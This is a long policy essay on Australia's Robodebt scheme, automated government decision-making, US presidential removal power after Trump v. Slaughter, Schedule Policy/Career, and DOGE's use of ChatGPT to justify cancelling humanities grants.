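Before Robodebt, compliance officers also compared tax records with reported earnings, but they chose only about 20,000 cases a year to investigate. If a recipient could not explain a discrepancy, an officer could require the employer to supply pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income too, but not automatically and on a much smaller scale. By late 2016 the software was sending about 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, the department would have needed more than 20 years to investigate the 433,000 people who eventually received unlawful debts.

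Before the automation, an officer requested the employer's records and judged whether the evidence proved a debt. The automation removed that officer, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work they had done in 2010. Murphy noted that many had great difficulty getting old payslips and bank statements. A government that demands money should normally have to show that the person owes it, but under Robodebt anyone who failed to disprove the software's figure became liable for it.

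The government could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, add a penalty or use private debt collectors. In 2017, Centrelink took $11,500 without warning from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

### Legal advice before the launch

Government lawyers spotted the legal problem before the scheme began. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later reconstructed what happened to their advice. Jonathan Beach's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a later judgment in the same class action, quotes the Commission's report at length.

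Officials at Human Services proposed the scheme in late 2014. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that the law required payments to be based on actual fortnightly earnings, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 a briefing paper told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the paper on 20 February and told the two departments to work on the necessary changes.

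By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not include the warning or mention averaging, and it said that no legislation was necessary. It also falsely claimed that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package that ministers expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of this reversal. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. The commission did not find that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because by then he may have come to believe the scheme needed no new law.

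Lebryk's legal objection at the US Treasury mattered because his department had to handle the payment files. The lawyers at Social Services had no similar leverage over Robodebt, since Human Services could build and run the software without them. Their advice would have sent the proposal to parliament, where elected members could have voted on averaging, so it would not have let officials overrule an elected government.

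Officials designed the scheme to give Morrison what they thought he wanted. He did not order reluctant officials to break the law, but he had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission described pressure for savings spreading down through both departments.

### Warnings from staff

Some officials continued to raise the problem. Kimber, one of the two men Withnell had misled, asked his superior Serena Wilson in late 2015 and again in 2016 whether they should warn the minister that the scheme might need legislation, Wilson told the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Colleen Taylor, a long-serving compliance officer at Human Services, told senior managers in early 2017 that the department was raising debts people did not owe. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, which the department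 left as a draft.

None of these people had to approve a debt before the software could issue it. If Taylor had refused to work on Robodebt cases, the letters would still have gone out. Under the older system, a compliance officer who refused to average someone's income could have prevented that debt, and a group of officers who refused could have slowed the programme.

Recipients and journalists began to criticise Robodebt publicly at the end of 2016. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, responded partly by using information about individual recipients in the media. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power that discouraged other people from complaining.

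### The ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal agencies but can only recommend changes. The office began looking into Robodebt in January 2017, and Human Services paused the system that month to improve it. Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response to the ombudsman. After a second request, the department gave the misleading explanation that it had revised the use of averaging since 2014 and that the old advice therefore concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman.

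In April 2017 the ombudsman concluded that the system was consistent with legislation and policy, and it resumed. The investigation therefore helped the government defend the scheme. Wilson's deception was probably not the only reason, since the Royal Commission also criticised the ombudsman's office (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. By 30 May 2017 it had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. These rulings settled only the individual cases, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on welfare. The government neither changed its method nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question publicly. Murphy thought either course could have avoided much of the hardship.

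An official who lost the same argument 29 times might hesitate to use it again, but the software would keep averaging people's income until someone changed its instructions.

### Amato and the class action

In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought a court case that finally forced the government to defend averaging in public. Victoria Legal Aid, which gives free legal assistance, helped her sue. Human Services then reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case, on behalf of Deanna Amato. In September 2019, while that case was pending, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law.

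On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to a Federal Court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, so the issue never went to a full trial. The official record contained nothing that could reasonably have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. Much the same legal objection had been raised in 2014. The department left it out of the Cabinet proposal but could not leave it out of a court case.

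The law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action eight days earlier, agreeing to charge nothing if it lost. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. The case established that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly $2,000 each. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and promised refunds, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator.

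In June 2021 Murphy approved a further $112 million in compensation, including legal costs. He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the government gave it more than 958,000 documents. The claimants' lawyers had never seen many of the papers that became public. Two members of the class action used the new evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement, and their lawyers added a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and knew of, or ignored, the risk of harm.

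Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on 23 June 2026, on top of the earlier $112 million. Up to $475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment. Relatives and others close to someone whose death was connected to a debt can also claim if they suffered a psychiatric illness as a result. Beach thought the misfeasance case was particularly strong for the period from 2017, but the settlement means no court has ruled on it. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

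The last individual payments are due by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The courts stopped Robodebt and recovered most of the money, but only after a few people with free lawyers had sued. By then, some people had already gone hungry or killed themselves.

### Findings against officials and ministers

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The Commission referred several people for further investigation in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

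The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. An independent inspector then found that the commission's head, Paul Brereton, should have kept out of that decision because he was connected to one of the six. The commission reconsidered and opened an investigation in April 2025.

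In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer them for prosecution, because the law barred prosecutors from using the admissions the two had made to its investigators.

The later investigation cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had blamed him for taking the proposal to Cabinet without asking why the stated need for legislation had disappeared within weeks. The investigation attributed his failure to notice this to shortcomings in the departments, AAP reported. Ministers have to rely on their officials for legal advice, but Morrison had signed the paper stating that the scheme needed a new law.

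The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that departments record why they had left any legal advice in draft, and that they have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to appeal, a plain explanation of how each system works, and access for independent experts to the system's rules. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. These measures would help outsiders find an unlawful rule, whereas some newer proposals would have a government AI agent refuse to apply it. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

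### Officials who decide cases and officials who design systems

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described this kind of agency before Robodebt, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with the public and decide each case individually. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still decide, but a computer guides them through each step. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

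Bovens and Zouridis studied the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. They saw advantages in automation, since software applies the same rule to everyone and no clerk can favour a friend. But discretion moves to the software's designers, who turn the statute into exact instructions. Courts and parliaments rarely examine the designers' choices as closely as they examine the statute.

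Robodebt's designers had to decide what the software should do when somebody did not answer a letter. They could have sent the case to an officer who would ask the employer for pay records. They chose income averaging instead, which in practice replaced the rule that parliament had written. The designers and their managers were therefore the best placed to stop the policy, but they were also promoting it.

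### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

An Australian tax case from the same period raised a more basic problem. In December 2014 a tax official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter asked for a lump sum of about $839,000 and said this included interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

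In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by thinking about the matter and then express it. The letter appeared to waive the interest, but there was no decision for the tax office to honour because the official had never considered whether to waive it.

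The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reasonable reader would take as its decision. His view better protects people who deal with automated agencies. Under the majority's approach, an agency could escape a promise because no person had thought about it before it was made. People might also struggle to challenge an automated refusal in court if the law allowed them to challenge only "decisions".

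Parliament can avoid this difficulty by statute. Australia's social security law treats a decision by an approved computer program as the department head's own, so people who received Robodebt demands had a decision to appeal against. But the rule only assigns legal responsibility and does not require the department head, or anyone else, to look at the case before the department sends a demand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

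Having officials decide each case would not necessarily have prevented the harm. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Software gave applications a risk score, and for a time it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials examined the files it selected and decided whether to stop or reclaim the benefit. They applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which parents often had to repay a whole year's benefits because of a small error, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it. The Dutch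 government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That June, the Australian opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) complained that Morrison had not sacked, demoted or sanctioned a single minister over Robodebt.

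## Presidential control of US officials after Trump v. Slaughter

Two departments and several ministers shared responsibility for Robodebt, which made it hard for voters to know whom to blame. Supporters of strong presidential power in the United States want to prevent such confusion by giving one elected person control over everyone who carries out federal law. On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices largely agreed with them in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president can now dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, for any reason or none. Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

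### The president's powers under Article II

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president and requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Neither clause mentions dismissing officials. Unitary executive theory is the view that the Constitution nevertheless gives the president control of everyone who exercises executive power. Its supporters argue that a president who cannot remove officials cannot make sure that they carry out the laws. Critics answer that the laws a president must faithfully execute include those that limit dismissals.

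A president who controls officials still needs legal authority for what he orders them to do. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, although no statute allowed it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the seizure was unlawful, and Truman gave the mills back.

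Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied wishes.

In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the steel mill owners sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer rather than President Truman. Judges still usually direct their orders at the officials who carry out a policy, and they can do this whether a cabinet secretary relies on clerks or on software.

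### From Myers to Slaughter

The argument over the president's power to dismiss officials began in 1789, when the first Congress created the State Department's predecessor. The House of Representatives deleted words that made the department's secretary "removable by the President", because they might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in Slaughter, treated this as proof that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot limit it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the House had debated only whether the president had such a power.

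In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that presidents must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that *Myers* did not decide whether Congress could require a reason for dismissal.

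*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) held that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving a legal cause. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his back pay. The justices ruled unanimously that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so the president could not dismiss its commissioners at will, as he could a postmaster. In *Youngstown*, Jackson gave this dismissal as his only example of a president acting when his power was at its "lowest ebb".

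Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection, covering matters such as nuclear safety, labour disputes and consumer products. But the Supreme Court gradually abandoned the reasoning behind Humphrey's Executor. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree". In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend for-cause protection to new kinds of agency.

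In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Lower courts sided with Slaughter because Humphrey's Executor concerned the same agency and statute.

Roberts overruled that precedent. He noted that the FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in the government's name. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts held that all of this is executive power, which belongs to the president, so the president must be able to remove those who use it. Congress can still create independent bodies to help with its own work, as long as they exercise no executive power.

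The majority's criticism of Humphrey's Executor is hard to answer, and the dissenters did not claim that today's FTC exercises no executive power. Their stronger argument is that Congress may attach conditions to the removal of officials who exercise it. The Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment, and Sotomayor noted that more than a dozen presidents had accepted the arrangement without vetoing it. She also argued that losing one protection weakens the others. By law no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners can belong to one party, but a president can now dismiss all the members from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

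Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents could not control them. The president now controls all of that power. Gorsuch imagined a business that is out of favour with the White House. It survives an investigation by the communications regulator, then faces a hostile FTC rule, and is then prosecuted for an offence created by the financial regulator. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

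According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be in office before an agency acts, or require votes from both parties. These rules would restrain the agency without protecting anyone's job, but they could leave it unable to act.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the justices protected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from this rule. Its governors have 14-year terms, and the law allows their removal only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

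In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three Slaughter dissenters. They held that judges can review whether a president had cause for a dismissal, and that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. They did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissing her.

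In *Trump v. Cook*, the majority upheld the for-cause protection of Federal Reserve governors, citing the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816. Both banks influenced the money supply and were largely free of presidential control. The government had not asked the justices to strike down the protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the ruling and *Slaughter*. Justice Clarence Thomas, also dissenting, called the ruling "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch", according to the ABA Journal.

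The exception for the Federal Reserve is awkward for unitary executive theory because the Federal Reserve also enforces laws against private banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power under the test in Slaughter. If history can justify independence for a central bank, other agencies will look for historical precedents to justify their own. For now, the Federal Reserve is the only agency whose leaders certainly keep this protection.

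The timing of judicial protection also mattered. Cook could keep voting on interest rates while she sued, but Slaughter spent most of her lawsuit out of office because the Supreme Court had suspended the order reinstating her.

### Officials below the heads of agencies

*Slaughter* concerned a principal officer, who leads an agency and needs the Senate's approval. The justices did not decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of inferior officers, who exercise some executive power under a superior's supervision, or of ordinary civil servants. Under *United States v. Perkins* (1886), Congress can restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by a department head. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld similar protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

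Both precedents survive, but Roberts's reasoning could undermine them. He quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president. Sotomayor objected that an official protected from removal anywhere in the chain would break it. The government's lawyer did not deny that the argument extends to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants.

It is also unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service, whether a president could directly dismiss an inferior officer when the law gives that power to a department head. If so, a refusal like Elliot Richardson's to fire the prosecutor Archibald Cox would not even delay the dismissal.

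Most civil servants can challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members presidents could previously dismiss only for cause. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep a dismissed board member, Cathy Harris, out of office because it judged that the board probably exercises considerable executive power. After Slaughter, presidents can probably choose which members remain to hear appeals against dismissals by their own agencies.

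### Schedule Policy/Career

The Trump administration has also reduced job security without waiting for the courts to decide these questions. Agencies can dismiss at will career officials in Schedule Policy/Career, an employment category for posts that influence policy.

Federal law has long denied the usual appeal rights to people in jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Earlier administrations applied this exemption only to political appointees. In October 2020 Trump created a new category, Schedule F, and ordered agencies to identify career posts that the exemption could also cover. Joe Biden cancelled the order in January 2021, before any agency had moved a post into Schedule F, and his administration issued a rule in 2024 to prevent its return. Trump revived the category on his first day back in office and renamed it.

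The Office of Personnel Management's rule *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) put the category into effect on 9 March. Agencies must still hire these officials on merit. The officials do not have to support the president politically, but they must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability", consistent with their oath to the Constitution. Agencies can dismiss them for failing to do so, without the usual notice procedures or an appeal to the board.

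The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) justifies the change partly by the difficulty of removing bad employees. It cites research in which only 41% of supervisors were confident they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26% for poor performance. The health department, which had about 90,000 employees, dismissed four to seven tenured staff a year for poor performance from 2022 to 2024. In a 2024 survey, 30% of its employees said poor performers in their unit typically stayed and continued to underperform.

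This is good evidence that agencies struggle to dismiss weak staff, but much weaker evidence for OPM's other claim, that "policy resistance" by career officials frustrates elected presidents. Most of the surveys asked about performance or misconduct and covered employees in all kinds of jobs. OPM supports its claim about resistance with examples, including press reports from early 2017 of officials pushing back against Trump, but examples cannot show how common resistance is. The procurement study by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu pointed to low morale rather than resistance.

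OPM received 40,500 comments on its proposal, and 94% opposed it. The commenters were not a representative sample of voters, and many were current or former officials with an interest in the outcome.

In June 2026 Trump moved roughly 8,000 posts, well under 1% of the federal workforce, into the new schedule. OPM had projected 50,000. But a president who can remove the people who draft rules and advise agency heads does not need the same power over every employee. The power to add posts may also influence officials still outside the schedule. OPM's guidance could cover many more jobs, because it extends to people who work with draft regulations or other unpublished policy proposals.

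Career status protected Harold Goldstein, the statistician who annoyed Nixon, from dismissal, but it would not do so if his post were in Schedule Policy/Career. Discrimination law would still forbid the agency from dismissing him because he was Jewish, but he would find it harder to prove that motive if the agency did not have to give its reasons.

Unions have challenged the schedule in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes two lawsuits, one in Washington and one in Maryland. Neither court had ruled on the schedule's legality by late March. The Washington judge had allowed the National Treasury Employees Union to update its case within 14 days of a presidential order moving posts into the schedule.

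The unions' challenge may depend largely on whether the president or an agency reclassified the posts. In *NTEU v. Horner*, an appeals court rejected an earlier reclassification because OPM had not supported its claim that new hiring examinations would cost too much. Courts can demand such explanations from agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. But the president is not an "agency" under that act, and the 2026 rule leaves the final choice of posts to the president. The unions must therefore persuade judges that Trump exceeded the powers Congress gave him, or find a flaw in what OPM and the other agencies did.

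### The democratic case for control

The argument for presidential control starts with elections, because the president and vice president are the only executive branch officials chosen by voters across the country. If the president does not control an agency that causes harm, he and the agency's leaders may blame each other. Alexander Hamilton, defending the Constitution in the 1780s, warned that several people sharing executive power would find it easier to hide their mistakes.

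Independence can also protect partisans, as Humphrey's case showed. Presidents had appointed him and the Senate had confirmed him, so politics had shaped the FTC from the beginning. For-cause protection gave him, a Republican appointee, power over part of Roosevelt's economic programme after voters had rejected the Republicans. Roberts adds that agencies free of the president's control tend to become more dependent on Congress, which controls their budgets.

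OPM similarly argues that strong job security for career staff is a fairly recent addition to the merit system and goes further than is needed to prevent patronage. Civil-service law from 1883 banned political hiring but left most officials easy to dismiss. In the 1940s, only veterans gained a right of appeal outside their agency.

Opponents reply that voters also elect Congress, and that Congress wrote the laws creating independent agencies. A regulator who follows one of those laws against the president's wishes is carrying out a democratic decision. Presidential elections also happen only every four years and cover many issues, so voters cannot reject one unfair investigation while keeping the rest of the president's programme. A second-term president cannot stand again. Gorsuch, who supports the president's power to remove officials, accepts that electoral accountability "cannot be the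 only thing".

The case for presidential control is strongest when officials obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike it. A president's election gives him a claim to their cooperation, but not to their help in breaking the law. However, a president who can dismiss officials at will need not give a reason, so he can remove them for refusing an unlawful order as easily as for obstructing a lawful policy.

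### Legal protection for refusing an order

US law gives many civil servants some protection in that situation. Section 2302 of the federal employment code forbids agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation. Congress extended this protection to orders that would break rules or regulations in 2017, after a court held that the earlier wording covered only statutes.

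The protection applies only if the order "would require" a breach of the law, so an official who refuses after misjudging the law may not be protected. Section 2302 also excludes policy-influencing posts, so the officials closest to major decisions, those in Schedule Policy/Career, lose this protection. Trump's order requires agencies to ban the same kinds of retaliation in their internal policies. But the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, enforces section 2302, whereas the agency whose order the official refused would enforce the internal policy.

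Whistleblower law protects employees who report wrongdoing. It leaves more room for mistakes, because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows a breach of law or serious misconduct. Employees can report to the Office of Special Counsel, to Congress or to an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a department. They must use authorised channels for classified information. The statute again excludes policy-influencing posts. Inspectors general are themselves vulnerable to dismissal. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

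Soldiers face a harder choice. They must obey lawful orders, and military law lets them assume an order is lawful unless it is clearly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Following orders is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. A soldier must therefore refuse to shoot a prisoner, but a soldier who refuses a deployment of doubtful legality may face a court martial, where a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

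This duty became the subject of a political dispute on 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling serving personnel that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behaviour that was "punishable by death". His administration objected that the lawmakers had not named an illegal order and were encouraging troops to distrust lawful ones. The first objection was fair, and a general warning does little to help a soldier judge a particular order. But the lawmakers had described the existing legal duty correctly.

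In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank. The next month a grand jury in Washington refused to indict the lawmakers, and federal judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment on free-speech grounds. Leon's ruling protected a retired officer's right to speak about the duty, but did not give serving soldiers more freedom to refuse orders.

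### Immunity for the president

A president who gives an unlawful order now has more protection from prosecution than the official who carries it out. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and prosecutors can overcome that presumption only by showing that a prosecution would not intrude on the executive branch's authority. They have no immunity for private acts.

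Roberts, again writing for the majority, reasoned that presidents who feared prosecution might hesitate to act boldly. He counted a president's discussions with the Justice Department as part of the core powers, even when the president threatens to dismiss an acting attorney general. Judges cannot ask whether a president had an improper motive for an official act. Nixon would probably have absolute immunity today for instructing Richardson to dismiss Cox.

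The ruling does not cover staff, so an aide, soldier or tax official who commits a crime on the president's orders can still face prosecution. That risk gives them a reason to refuse. A president can weaken that reason by promising a pardon, though pardons cover only federal crimes. If software does the aide's work, the threat of prosecution can deter fewer people. Prosecutors might still charge someone who knowingly set up or ran the system for a criminal purpose, but they would have to prove what that person knew.

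### What still applies when software carries out the order

Some of these rules restrict what the government may do, whether a person or an AI system does it. Others only help a person who might refuse an order. The difference matters if a White House wants to use AI to exert presidential control.

| Rule | Effect if software replaces the official |
|---|---|
| Statutes and the Constitution | The order remains unlawful, and a court can block it |
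| Congress's control of spending | The limits on money remain, but criminal penalties need a human offender |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Agencies must still follow procedures and give reasons |
| Due process | People can still claim notice and a hearing before losing certain rights or property |
| For-cause protection and appeals | They help only the officials who remain |
| Ban on punishing refusal | It has no use where no employee receives the order |
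| Whistleblower protection | It helps staff who can see what the system is doing |
| Soldiers' duty to refuse | It applies to commanders and operators, not to the software |

Slaughter did not weaken the first four rules directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Under the APA, an agency making a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision, even if it uses AI to work faster. An agency would also struggle to show a court that it had reasoned properly if its only explanation was that its model had recommended the decision.

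The APA should also avoid some of the difficulty in the Australian Pintarich case, where judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision. The APA allows review of "agency action", which includes sanctions, denials of benefits and failures to act. So a US court could probably review an automated refusal without first finding that an official had considered it, although the government might still argue that the refusal was not final.

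The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects people affected by federal decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer a hearing before it stopped someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the federal government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. Under *Mathews*, the process a person can demand depends on what they stand to lose, the risk of error and the cost to the government. A programme as error-prone as Robodebt would be hard to defend under that test, but a court could rule on it only if someone sued.

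These rules mostly work through lawsuits, whereas an official who refuses an unlawful order can stop it before anyone has to sue. Job protections made refusing less risky, but Slaughter and Schedule Policy/Career have weakened them. Restoring those protections would do little for tasks that officials no longer perform.

Even the spending rules rely partly on officials' fear of punishment. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for an "officer or employee" to knowingly and wilfully spend more than Congress has provided. Officials who certify illegal payments can owe the money themselves, a liability David Lebryk raised at the Treasury. Payment software can't be fined or jailed, so unless the law holds an official responsible for what it pays, nobody inside the agency has the same reason to object.

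## AI directed from the centre of the US executive branch

In spring 2025, two employees of DOGE, the cost-cutting body inside the president's office, cancelled more than 1,400 grants that another agency had awarded. They used a chatbot to find reasons for many of the cancellations. The resulting lawsuits produced an unusually detailed record of how a small team near the president can use AI to take over an agency's decisions.

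### The humanities grants

The agency was the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which Congress created in 1965 to support research, museums and archives. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how it normally awards money. Expert panels review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council that includes 26 private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and in the examples he recalled, the recipients had broken the terms.

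In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. To comply, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded under Joe Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox took the grants that staff had rated "not applicable", pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh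 read the applications.

ChatGPT applied the DEI label to grants for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, producing an edition of ancient Roman laws, and digitising old Boston Pops concerts. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because of the DEI label.

Michael McDonald, the acting chair, tried to save some of the projects, without knowing that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the explanation showed no connection with DEI. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The day before, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic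 to hurry McDonald. He said DOGE worked quickly to avoid government employees "dragging their feet on cancellations". Fox sent the cancellation notices himself from email addresses outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

Scholarly associations and grant recipients sued in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned DOGE's part in the decisions or any use of AI. After McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more, and ChatGPT's role became known. One of the associations, ACLS, has published depositions and exhibits from the case (ACLS, 2026).

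The government then argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the two were not separate actors. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. By then the cancellations had been in effect for 13 months. An earlier order had stopped the government from spending the money on anything else, but the final ruling did not require it to pay the recipients immediately.

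ChatGPT's output probably did not determine whether most of the grants were cancelled. Before the meeting in March, Fox had already used keyword searches to sort grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate", and only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived. ChatGPT supplied written reasons for cancelling hundreds of grants that the agency's own staff had found unobjectionable. Without it, DOGE would have needed people to write those reasons, and somebody who knew the subject might have objected that there were none.

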